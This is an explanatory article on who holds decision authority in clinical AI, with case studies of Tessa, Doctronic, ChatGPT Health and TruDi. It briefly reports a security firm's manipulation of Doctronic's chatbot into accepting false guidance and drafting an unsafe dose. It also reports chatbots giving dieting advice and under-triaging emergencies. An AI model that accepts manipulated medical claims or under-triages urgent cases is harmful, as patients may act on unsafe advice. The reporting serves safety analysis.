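# Decision Authority in Clinical AI: Failures of Deployed Systems and the Designs Proposed in Response

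## What is decision authority in a clinical AI system?

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning to support patient care or carry out part of it. Hospitals, insurers and technology companies use it to read scans, predict which patients will get worse, sort messages, draft notes and answer patients' questions. Some products only show information to a doctor or nurse, others recommend a course of action, and some now carry one out.

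Decision authority is the power to cause or block a clinical action, or to change the rules that govern it. This means power in practice, which may differ from the power that a job title or policy document grants. A clinical action is any output of the system that changes care, such as an urgency level, a prescription, a dose, an entry in the medical record or a refusal of insurance coverage.

### One message, three systems

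Suppose a patient writes to a clinic about "tightness in my chest since this morning". According to *Chest pain*, an advice page from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), most chest pain is not a sign of anything serious. The page advises calling an ambulance for sudden pain or discomfort that does not go away, which can feel like squeezing or pressure, because it could be a heart attack. For pain that comes and goes, it recommends seeing a family doctor. The patient's message fits both descriptions, because the tightness may have lasted for hours or may have come and gone.

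Somebody has to read the message and act on it. Medical assistants or care coordinators usually see such messages first and then pass them to a physician (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026, *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*). Three clinics could bring software into that step in different ways.

At one clinic, a large language model (a model trained on text to generate text) condenses the message and the patient's record into a few lines. A nurse reads this summary and decides whether to call an ambulance, book an appointment or phone the patient with a question. Emergency departments already use similar tools. Xi (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence*, summarises an evaluation in which nurses with an AI triage aid more accurately identified patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department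 faster.

Another clinic sets the urgency level with fixed rules, meaning explicit logic outside the model that gives the same result for the same recorded facts. The NHS advises people to call 999, the emergency number, for chest pain that feels tight or like squeezing, and this advice could serve as such a rule almost word for word. Once the software has recorded "chest pain, tight", the rule assigns the highest urgency without needing a nurse to agree. A telemedicine service described in *Real-world deployment and longitudinal evaluation of a human-in-the-loop telemedicine communication support system* also uses fixed rules, which sort blood pressure, heart rate, temperature and self-reported well-being into normal, abnormal and critical ranges. The rules then trigger messages from templates that clinicians revised beforehand.

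In the last clinic, a chatbot reads the patient's message and replies with advice, such as to rest and see whether the feeling passes, or to call an ambulance. No clinician sees the exchange before the patient acts on it. Tai-Seale, Millen and colleagues (2026), in *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal*, studied a more limited version of this design, an assistant that explained people's own test results inside a test copy of a hospital's patient portal. One patient, whose pathology report listed several polyps in the colon, asked how much to worry about them. This is nominally a request for an explanation, but the answer may well determine whether the patient calls a doctor. Members of the research team checked some answers at the start, but after that they neither logged the outputs nor systematically reviewed them for unsafe advice. The vendor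 has since built automated tests with periodic human audits.

### Five powers

Several different powers shape what happens to the patient in these clinics, and different people or systems may hold them, so "the nurse decides" and "the AI decides" are both poor descriptions.

| Power | Nurse with an AI summary | Fixed rules set the urgency | Chatbot advises the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules | The clinic, through its triage protocol; the vendor, through its instructions to the model | The clinicians and engineers who choose danger signs and thresholds | The developer, through training and instructions |
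| Interpreting the patient's facts | The model, then the nurse | The form or model that turns the message into recorded facts | The model |
| Choosing the action | The nurse | The rules | The model |
| Approving or vetoing it | The nurse, or a physician the nurse consults | Nobody, unless the clinic adds a review step | Only the patient, who can ignore the advice |
| Stopping or altering the system | The clinic and the vendor | The clinic and the vendor | Mostly the developer |

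The people who write the system's rules make decisions about patients who have not yet sent a message. If a committee sets "chest pain with sweating" as the danger sign and leaves out tightness alone, it has already decided the urgency level of a patient who later reports only tightness. That patient's record will not name the committee's members.

The power to interpret what a patient writes is easy to overlook, especially in the rule-based clinic. The patient wrote "tightness", not "pain". If the language model that fills in the facts records "mild chest discomfort", the NHS-style rule does not fire. The rule works as written, but the patient still gets the wrong urgency level because the model's interpretation determines whether the rule applies.

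Choosing an action and approving it can also be separate roles. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with rules, describes a design in which the model proposes an action and a rule allows it, refuses it with a reason, or narrows what the model may propose. The rule has the veto that a person has in the nurse's clinic. A veto gives less control than it appears to if whoever holds it sees only the options the model selected.

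The power to stop or change the system has the broadest effect, and it is often unclear who holds it. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a guide for academic medical centres, asks hospitals to decide in advance who may pause and restart a system, what staff do while it is paused, and how often they test the pause switch. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), a white paper that draws on discussions with hospital leaders, developers and regulators, reports that clear accountability for individual tools is often lacking. It calls for each hospital to specify who manages version updates and who makes final safety decisions. Updates matter as much as shutdowns because a vendor may replace the model overnight with one that interprets "tightness" differently, without anyone at the clinic having decided on the change.

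Most published schemes instead place a system on a single scale of autonomy. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this approach back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank developed for the remote control of undersea equipment. For medicine, *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) proposes three levels: assisted, where a clinician confirms every decision; cooperative, where the software plans the work and a clinician reviews the result and can override it; and fully autonomous, with minimal oversight. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) similarly grades the software's permissions, from raising alerts, to recommending, to taking limited action on its own, and would let a system move up only as evidence of safe behaviour accumulates.

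Such scales are useful for policy, but a single number leaves out a lot. *Can We Rely on Language Models to Orchestrate Services* (2026), which concerns computer networks rather than medicine, distinguishes the rights to select an action, authorise it, execute it and recover from it. It concludes that words like "autonomous" do not specify which of these rights a model has. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) also distinguishes whether an action needs human approval from whether it can be undone. A clinic can correct a wrong urgency level within minutes if somebody notices it, but it cannot take back advice that a patient has already followed.

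### The basic kinds of clinical AI

Large language models can interpret a message in the patient's own words, which older software could not do well. Their answers to identical input can vary between runs, and a fluent answer can be wrong.

A predictive risk score estimates the chance of an event, such as a heart attack within ten years, from facts in the patient's record. The score has no authority until someone attaches a consequence to it. If a hospital pages a doctor whenever the score passes 8%, the score triggers a clinical action, and the person who chose the 8% threshold decided when that happens.

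Decision support is software that informs or recommends and leaves the decision to a person. A risk score, a set of fixed rules or a language model can fill this role. In the United States, the role affects whether software is regulated as a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains which products fall outside that regulation. They must not analyse medical images or signals. They must work from medical information about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines, and they must support recommendations to a health professional. That professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software. Software that makes recommendations to patients counts as a device, and so the chatbot does too, although the FDA may choose not to enforce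 its requirements for some products.

In an autonomous system, clinical actions take effect without a person first approving the particular case. Software of any complexity can meet this definition. The rule-based clinic runs an autonomous system if its urgency levels take effect unreviewed, even if it uses only a few simple rules.

### Who signs, and whose judgement settles the case

Formal authority belongs to whoever the law, the job description or the signature line names as the decision-maker. Practical authority belongs to the person or system that actually settles the case. In the nurse's clinic, both seem to belong to the nurse. Suppose, however, that the summary reads "anxiety, similar episode in March, resolved without treatment", forty other messages are waiting, and the nurse clicks "routine". Although the nurse signed the decision, the model's selection of details for the summary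 probably determined it.

*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* argues that a person who approves an AI-generated order in under five seconds is technically in the loop but exercises no meaningful oversight. Part of the cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The guide recommends that hospitals track how often clinicians override the software, and warns that a rate near zero may mean clinicians are approving outputs without really checking them. A nearly perfect system would also produce few overrides, so a hospital can interpret a low rate only if it knows how many of the accepted outputs were wrong.

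The design of the software can shift practical authority before anyone clicks. Aiersilan (2026), in *Algorithmic Authority and the Clinical Standard of Care*, argues that choices about training data, the model's objective and the screen layout work as a form of medical regulation because they steer a physician's attention. Aiersilan therefore proposes giving clinicians a separate route to the raw evidence and an interface that prompts them for a reason whenever they agree or disagree with the system. The essay is conceptual and reports no trial of the proposal. The example illustrates its claim about attention, since a nurse would start from "tightness" if she read the patient's own words first, but from "anxiety" if she read the summary first.

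Practical authority also covers the cases that no person sees. If a clinic's software reads every message and passes only the worrying ones to a nurse, the nurse has the final say on those, but the software decides the rest, at least until someone reads them. Basu and colleagues tested this kind of screening on 2,000 real text messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Physicians judged that 165 of the messages described something dangerous. One screening tool that met the team's target for use with clinician review caught 85.5% of these. Per 1,000 messages, it sent 729 to a clinician and missed 12 dangerous ones. A second workflow missed only five, but it left clinicians to read 878 of every 1,000 messages.

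*Hospital-run AI rivals cloud models in flagging urgent portal messages* (Bruce, 2026) reports much better results from the hospital group Mass General Brigham, where OpenAI's GPT-5 missed none of the 134 urgent messages in a set of 1,303. Basu and colleagues included models newer than GPT-5, so weaker models probably do not explain the gap. Their patients wrote short, colloquial messages at a reading level between fourth and fifth grade, and the two teams may have defined "urgent" differently. A clinic that lets software make the final decision on unflagged messages would have to measure how many urgent messages the software misses among its own patients.

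Hospitals are making this kind of shift now. Hughes (2026), in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, reports that the institute is extending an AI voice agent to all eight of its North Carolina sites after a pilot cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds. The figure does not measure patient safety. The nurses keep their formal role, but such an agent influences which callers reach them and how soon.

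### Hazards, safety cases and the order of risk controls

Safety engineers start from the harm and work backwards. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to patient harm. In the chatbot's clinic, one hazard is that a patient with a possible heart attack has just been advised to wait. The harm is the damage to the heart if the patient waits. Basu and colleagues use "hazard" for the danger in the patient's message, but here it means a state of the system, which a designer can do something about.

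A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the nurse's clinic, the claim might be that every patient with danger signs gets a call within ten minutes, and the evidence might be records of response times and of how often nurses caught a misleading summary. The argument applies only to the stated use, so evidence from weekdays with two nurses on duty does not cover a Sunday night when no nurse is on duty.

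ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, ranks the ways of dealing with a hazard. BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, from the British standards body, sets out the order:

- Manufacturers should first try to make the design inherently safe, so that the hazardous situation cannot occur. BSI's examples include a single-use device that nobody can use twice.
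- Where that is impossible, they add protective measures, such as covers against electric shock or alarms that call for immediate attention.
- If the risk is still too high, they give users information: warnings, instructions and training.

For the chest-tightness message, the clinic could remove the hazard of false reassurance by leaving out the advice function, so that the software forwards messages but cannot tell a patient to wait. A protective measure would keep the advice function but send every message that mentions chest symptoms to a nurse, with an alarm if nobody opens it within five minutes. An information measure would be a line under the chat box telling people with chest pain to call an ambulance. That line works only if a frightened patient reads it and recognises "tightness" as chest pain.

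Vendors and hospitals often answer worries about clinical AI by stating that a clinician makes the final decision. Where that safeguard falls in the ranking of risk controls depends on how it is implemented. If it is only an instruction in the manual to check the output, it is information for safety, the weakest kind of control. *Risk minimization*, from the Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical-device rules, puts even a pop-up warning about two interacting drugs in that category. If the software holds every action until a clinician has opened the record and approved it, the review is a protective measure, which is a stronger control but still depends on the clinician's attention that day. Neither version removes the hazard by design, so a manufacturer that relies on clinician review should first explain why it could not do so.

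The standard also requires the manufacturer to prove both that the control is in place and that it works. A log with an approval for every case proves only that the approval step exists and that people complete it. To show that the review works, the manufacturer would need to know how many wrong outputs the clinicians stopped. BSI adds that a control must not introduce new risks. A review queue can do so by delaying urgent messages. For example, a message about chest tightness may wait for approval behind thirty refill requests.

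The claim is weakest in urgent cases. The FDA does not accept that a professional can independently review the reasoning of software for critical, time-sensitive decisions, because the professional is unlikely to have time. A possible heart attack is such a case, and the nurse with forty messages waiting would have to find time to review the software's reasoning.

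## What went wrong when chatbots dealt directly with patients?

Tessa, a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders, gave dieting advice in 2023, and the charity that offered it took it offline. In January 2026, outside testers manipulated the public chatbot of Doctronic, a New York start-up that also runs a telehealth clinic. The same month, researchers tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health feature, on written cases and found that it often rated two kinds of emergency as less urgent than they were. No published account confirms that a patient was injured in any of these cases. Different parties held the five powers in each case.

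| | Tessa | Doctronic's public chatbot | ChatGPT Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules | University researchers wrote the replies; the supplier later let a model generate new ones | The company, including physicians who write its medical guidelines | OpenAI |
| Interpreting the patient's facts | The software | The model | The model |
| Choosing the action | The prewritten program, later a generative model for some answers | The model | The model |
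| Approving or vetoing it | Only the user | The user for advice; a physician for prescriptions, except refills in a Utah pilot | Only the user |
| Stopping or altering the system | The supplier could alter it; the charity could withdraw it | The company | OpenAI |
| What observers saw | Dieting advice to a woman with a history of an eating disorder | Unsafe text during a deliberate attack | Wrong urgency levels for invented patients |

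### Tessa: the supplier changed what the chatbot could say

Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a clinical psychologist at Washington University, helped lead the team that built Tessa with money from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity. The version they tested could send only replies that the team had written in advance. She explained in Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) that AI was not ready for these patients. Limiting Tessa to prewritten replies was safety by design in the ISO 14971 ranking, because the program could pick the wrong reply but could not compose a diet plan.

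Cass, a company, ran the chatbot Tessa for NEDA free of charge. In 2022 it added a question-and-answer feature built on generative AI, as part of what its founder, Michiel Rauws, called a systems upgrade. Tessa could then give answers that no specialist had seen. The research team's evidence came from a version without this feature, so it no longer covered the product in use.

Sharon Maxwell, a consultant in the field who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, tried Tessa in late May 2023. When she asked how it supported people with eating disorders, its advice included losing one to two pounds a week, eating no more than 2,000 calories a day and keeping a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Maxwell said that a focus on weight loss fuels an eating disorder, though most listeners might find the advice harmless. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris,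 2023) reports her account that NEDA officials first called her claims a lie on social media, then deleted the post once she sent screenshots. A psychologist, Alexis Conason, then reproduced the problem. NEDA took Tessa offline less than a day after receiving the screenshots.

Cass and NEDA disagree about whether NEDA authorised the generative feature. Rauws said that NEDA's contract covered it. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, said that Cass never told NEDA about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it. These statements could both be true if the contract permitted upgrades in general terms and nobody at NEDA realised that one of them would let the software write its own answers.

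Earlier complaints complicate both accounts. In October 2022, NEDA passed on screenshots from Monika Ostroff, the head of another eating-disorder organisation, in which Tessa steered her away from "unhealthy" snacks such as chips. Rauws says this line was part of Tessa's prewritten text, and Fitzsimmons-Craft says her team did not write it. If both are right, someone else had added to the script. Early in 2023, according to Rauws, NEDA reported a generated answer that fell outside its guidelines, and Cass dealt with it at once. Thompson says she does not know which incident he means. If Rauws is right, someone at NEDA had seen the generative feature go wrong months before Maxwell did. By these accounts, Cass corrected the answer each time and left the feature running.

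The clinical team had written Tessa's replies but had no say over whether the software used only those replies, because Cass operated the system. NEDA could withdraw the product, and did so quickly, but only after someone noticed the fault. Morris's article on the withdrawal, citing Fitzsimmons-Craft, still described Tessa as having a limited number of responses, months after the upgrade had made that untrue. A contract requiring the clinical team's approval for any new source of answers would have let the people with the expertise veto the change.

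Nobody has confirmed that Tessa's advice made anyone ill, and NEDA said only that the chatbot "may have given" harmful information. Maxwell, who was trying it out, recognised the advice as dangerous, but someone in the middle of a relapse might not have. NEDA was also closing a helpline that had served nearly 70,000 people in the previous year. Thompson had told the helpline's volunteers in March that the charity would begin to pivot to Tessa, although she later described the closure and the move to Tessa as separate decisions.

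### Doctronic: unsafe text without a prescription

In January 2026, testers from the security firm Mindgard got Doctronic's public chatbot to accept false medical guidance and put an unsafe dose in a note meant for a clinician. The test involved no patients, and the press reports do not suggest that anyone received a drug because of it.

Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, replied in MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* that the text "doesn't authorize a prescription". He said the manipulation affected a single session and changed nothing for other users, and that the company's Utah refill pilot runs on a structurally different system. In Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*, he said that a licensed physician reviews every prescription in other states, and that all the company's programmes exclude controlled drugs, whatever a conversation or generated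 note contains.

This is a good answer to the charge that a manipulated chatbot could hand out opioids. If the software that issues prescriptions ignores what the chatbot writes, an unsafe sentence cannot become a prescription by itself. But when the chatbot's note already includes a dose, the physician starts from that dose, and Pavelle's assurance depends on the physician noticing if it is wrong. Most physicians would notice a grossly excessive dose of a well-known opioid, but a smaller error in a drug they rarely prescribe would be harder to catch.

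The reply also leaves out the patient, who may have medicines at home or buy them without a prescription. The chatbot can give advice without anyone's approval, so blocking it from prescribing does not prevent bad advice. Adam Oskowitz, the other chief executive, described two safeguards that do apply to advice: a second AI layer that monitors conversations for risky behaviour and emergencies, and medical guidelines that limit misinformation for people who are not trying to mislead the system. His distinction is fair, because the testers set out to deceive the chatbot. However, patients sometimes repeat false medical claims in good faith, and a test based on deliberate deception does not measure how often the chatbot would accept those claims.

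The company had the power to repair the chatbot, but the testers' account suggests that it handled their report poorly. According to Axios, Mindgard contacted Doctronic's support team on 23 January and received an automated message two days later saying that the issue was resolved. Mindgard wrote again to say that the flaws remained, and the ticket was closed a second time. If this account is accurate, a safety report had to get through a support queue before it reached anyone who could act on it. Pavelle said that the company welcomes such research and tests its own systems in the same way.

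### ChatGPT Health: the danger named, the patient told to wait

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 and said one of its purposes was to help recommend how urgently a user should follow up with a clinician. The company says the product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, but advising someone when to see a doctor is still a clinical action.

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested ChatGPT Health within days of its launch. They wrote 30 scenarios from 21 clinical areas, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood results and vital signs. For each of these 60 written cases, three physicians set the correct urgency on a four-level scale: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency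 department now. The team then varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient passed on somebody else's false reassurance or alarm, and whether there was an obstacle to care, such as missing insurance. Each of these four details had two options, so each case was tested under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 responses.

In the half of the vignettes that had a single correct triage level, ChatGPT Health did well in the middle of the scale and badly at both ends. It chose correctly in 93% of semi-urgent responses and 77% of urgent ones, but in only 35% of non-urgent responses and 48% of emergencies. In the other 65% of non-urgent responses, it over-triaged the case, meaning that it rated it as more urgent than it was. These errors were mostly mild. It usually suggested a scheduled appointment to somebody who could have stayed at home, and it never sent the patient to an emergency department.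 In the other 52% of emergency responses, it under-triaged the case, rating it as less urgent than it was, and always advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

The 52% figure represents 33 misses in 64 responses, all from four vignettes about either a worsening asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin turns the blood acidic. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In a separate check on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection (a tear in the body's main artery), ChatGPT Health missed none of the emergencies in 128 responses. The data are therefore too narrow to support a headline such as Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026).

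The wording of the missed cases is more informative than the miss rate. In the asthma cases, ChatGPT Health described slightly raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well". It then discounted the sign because the findings did not prove immediate respiratory failure and the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". It interpreted the facts correctly, but nothing in its answers tied the recommended action to that interpretation. A language model generates the warning and then the recommendation as text, and the warning makes an urgent recommendation more likely but does not guarantee it.

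The model also seems to have applied the wrong standard of proof. It in effect checked whether the patient was already in respiratory failure, whereas a triage nurse asks whether the patient might be in a few hours, because an unnecessary hospital visit does far less harm than keeping a dying person at home. Ramaswamy and colleagues similarly conclude that the model recognised classic emergencies but failed where the urgency depended on how the illness was developing.

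Adding measurements raised accuracy across the clear cases from 55% to 78%, but it did not always help. All five ketoacidosis misses came from the version with laboratory results, and some of those responses cited normal potassium and creatinine as reassuring. With so few cases this may be chance, but it fits the asthma pattern, in which the model gave a reassuring detail more weight than a danger sign.

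The patient's account could also shift the advice. In vignettes where physicians considered two urgency levels acceptable, someone else's false reassurance or alarm raised the share of changed recommendations from 3% to 13%, though nearly all of them stayed within those two levels.

ChatGPT Health had one safeguard outside the text of its answers, a banner that directs people to a suicide and crisis line. In one vignette, a 27-year-old described suicidal thoughts and a possible method. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when it also contained normal blood results, which have no bearing on suicide risk. Across 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in only four. It appeared more reliably for patients who had not identified a method than for those who had, although identifying a method indicates higher risk.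 The banner held a small but important share of decision authority because it could put a patient in touch with a person, yet irrelevant data could stop it from appearing. Healthcare Brew (2026) mentions a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach", but the allegation concerns OpenAI's chatbot in general, and this test neither supports nor refutes it.

### How much of the result came from the test itself

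OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study design was "a misleading reflection" of how the product performs in real situations. According to Medical Economics, the company argued that people exchange several messages with the chatbot and answer its follow-up questions, whereas the researchers demanded one verdict on one message. It added that only a limited number of people had access at the time. The study's publicity was misleading about the number of users. Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution, said in its press statement *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) that the tool had about 40 million daily users, but OpenAI had published that figure for health questions across all of ChatGPT.

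Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the same 60 vignettes, without the 16 variations, and changed the format while keeping the medical facts fixed. The original prompt had told the model to pick a letter from A to D, to use only the information in the message, and to choose even where it would normally ask a question.

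| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage in the four emergency vignettes | Acceptable level, all 60 vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original instructions | 17% | 82% |
| Original | Free text | 35% | 81% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | Free text | 50% | 79% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | One letter only | 21% | 84% |

The answers behind the 50% do not seem to confirm the original study, although the figure alone appears to. Every free-text answer scored as a miss told the patient to get care the same day, often adding that they should go to the emergency department if a glucose reading was high or if they could not take one. The four-level scale has no category for same-day care, and the two language models that scored the answers were instructed to ignore contingencies, so they put this advice in the 24-to-48-hour category.

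Format can also push the result the other way. In an earlier experiment with their own asthma case, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the emergency letter in none of 25 attempts, yet recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer in prose. They first concluded that natural conversation restores the models' performance, but withdrew that general claim after the larger study. They also cite work on smaller open models whose internal signals for medical concepts were active while the model read the case but inactive when it produced the letter. A similar gap might help explain how ChatGPT Health could describe a danger correctly and then pick the wrong level, but nobody has examined that product's internals.

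Part of the dispute is whether an asthma patient who can still speak in full sentences after four inhaler doses must go to the emergency department at once. The physician who audited the replication did not accept this. Ramaswamy and colleagues' three physicians agreed closely with one another, and the team wrote that no experienced clinician would delay such a patient. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses, so much of the headline figure depends on who is right.

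Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge two gaps in their replication. They could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region, and because each format produced a fresh answer, they cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in the scoring. Some failures also occurred with a different model. Across all 16 variations of the original symptom-only prompts, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time, but Claude Opus did so in only 7 of 16 responses for asthma and 9 of 16 for ketoacidosis. The criticism rules out 52% as an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails people in an emergency, but it does not account for the problem with the crisis banner, which was unrelated to the letter format.

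OpenAI's appeal to conversation also has a drawback. In the replication, 60% of free-text answers made the decision to seek emergency care depend on information the model did not have, such as a glucose reading or whether the tightness would return. A good clinician on the telephone does the same but waits for the answer, whereas a chatbot that gives conditional advice leaves the patient to take the reading, judge it and come back. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call for tests with scripted patient replies, so that the model can ask its questions before being scored.

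### What later models changed

OpenAI has since changed the models. Its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, which is free to use, recognises the need for urgent care better than earlier models. Physicians compared 3,500 responses from the new model, older models and other physicians, and found fewer missed danger signs and missed referrals in the new model's answers than in either other group. OpenAI ran this evaluation itself, and it covered only written answers, not what patients did next. *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI began offering the health feature to all adult users in the United States in July, with a still stronger model for those who pay.

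Outside tests also suggest improvement but still find dangerous misses. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared chatbots on patients' respiratory questions and found that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 7 of 150 responses. Of the 50 high-risk responses, ChatGPT under-triaged in 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. ChatGPT's 8% rate on high-risk responses is far below the earlier 52%, but the cases and scoring differ, so the gap does not measure progress.

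Chatbots seem to perform worse in mental health. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, ChatGPT under-triaged in 10% of responses and gave a complete crisis response in only 12 of the 30 cases that needed one, and the two other chatbots did worse. These tests used general-purpose chatbots, so they provide little evidence of how a product that also draws on a person's medical records would perform.

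### The patient as the only check

With ChatGPT Health, as with Tessa, the only person who could reject a bad answer was the user who had asked the question. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how well people do in that position. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK everyday medical scenarios and asked what care the person in the scenario needed, from self-care to an ambulance, and which conditions might be responsible. They randomly assigned each participant to use either one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever the participant would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website.

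| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People using a chatbot did not benefit from its medical knowledge. They chose the right level of care about as often as people without one, and the people without one had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

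In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out information needed to identify the condition, and the person supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also gave inconsistent answers. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Neither could have known from a single conversation that the advice depended on a small difference in phrasing.

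People also struggled to pick out the good suggestions. The models mentioned about two possible conditions per conversation, and 34% of those were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 39% were correct, so their judgement filtered out few of the errors. Human review that adds only five percentage points is a weak safeguard, and these participants were calm, paid and working from a clear written scenario, which put them in a better position to judge than somebody with chest pain at night.

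A chatbot's tone gives little warning that its answer is wrong. One of Bean and colleagues' participants explained a choice by saying the AI had seemed "pretty confident". *But it sounded confident* describes the danger that people act on such advice without consulting a professional. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of 1,665 responses, and in all 23 cases where they under-triaged an emergency. Calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often a system is right, was too poor for patients to rely on these ratings.

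Disclaimers do not solve this problem. OpenAI encourages users to verify important information and to discuss medical decisions with a healthcare provider. This advice is only information for safety, and it is hardest to follow for people who have no doctor to call. It also works badly when the chatbot underestimates how urgent a case is, because a person who has just read that an appointment in two days will do has little reason to seek a second opinion tonight.

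Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, defends the use of these tools in Michigan Public's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), arguing that their advice is much better than nothing and that care is hard to afford and to reach. The fair comparison is with what people would otherwise do, and when Bean and colleagues made it, they found that chatbots did not help people choose the right level of care. But they collected their data in 2024, with models far weaker than today's, and they leave open whether better models would help real users or only widen the gap between a model's medical knowledge and what people get from it. Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, a commentary for family doctors, that the remedy is for chatbots to get much better at asking for facts that patients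 do not know are relevant. They would then depend less on the patient's first message, but the patient would still be the only one to judge the answer.

Developers cannot easily find out in advance how well a chatbot will work with real patients. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with language models playing the patients, a cheap and common way to test medical chatbots. The simulated patients chose the right level of care 57% of the time, much more often than the real ones did, and their results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would get wrong.

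Evidence of harm in actual use is sparse. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates between 2% and 17% and no study that reported a serious adverse event attributable to AI triage. This is mildly reassuring, but a patient who gets worse after staying home on a chatbot's advice may never appear in the developer's data. One confirmed failure with a real user involved jAImes, a chatbot that a patient foundation runs for people with Parkinson's disease. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot* reports that an explicitly suicidal message did not trigger the chatbot's emergency protocol. The team evaluated the complete record of conversations from the first day, but only in retrospect, so nobody was monitoring the conversation when the user sent that message.

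## What went wrong when a professional was supposed to decide?

Professionals are better placed than patients to notice that software is wrong, and many products leave the decision to them. Surgeons use TruDi to navigate during sinus operations, hospital staff receive alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, and clinicians read records that a language model helped to write. Insurance staff consult nH Predict, which estimates how many days of care a patient will need. In each case a person formally made the decision, but often the software supplied a fact they could not easily check, or their employer had set a rule for acting on its output.

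The evidence is stronger for the sepsis model than for TruDi and nH Predict. Researchers have measured the sepsis model's accuracy on hundreds of thousands of hospital visits, while public information about the other two comes mostly from unconfirmed reports and ongoing lawsuits.

### TruDi: where the surgeon thinks the instrument is

Sinus surgeons work close to the brain and to the carotid arteries that supply it. A navigation system shows them on a screen where the tip of an instrument is inside the patient's head. TruDi, one such system, had been on the market for about three years when Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that the system would use machine learning. The new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon picks, according to *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise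 of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation published in Tuoi Tre News.

Before the change, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since then, it has received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. According to these reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly after TruDi allegedly showed surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

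Reports rose sharply, from eight in about three years to at least 100 in about four, but calculating an injury rate would require the number of operations in each period. A product that sells well also collects more reports. The FDA cautions that such reports often lack detail, that one incident can produce several of them, and that they are not enough on their own to assign blame. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. It sees "no credible evidence" of a causal link between the injuries and either TruDi or its AI.

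According to Acclarent, the machine learning labels anatomy and plans a route. Most of the injury reports, however, concern the position of the instrument, which a navigation system has to show with or without machine learning. The 2021 update may have disturbed the position display, the fault may be older, or the tracking may have become inaccurate for reasons unrelated to the software. To tell which happened, investigators would need a log of each operation with the software version, the position shown on the screen and the true position of the instrument's tip.

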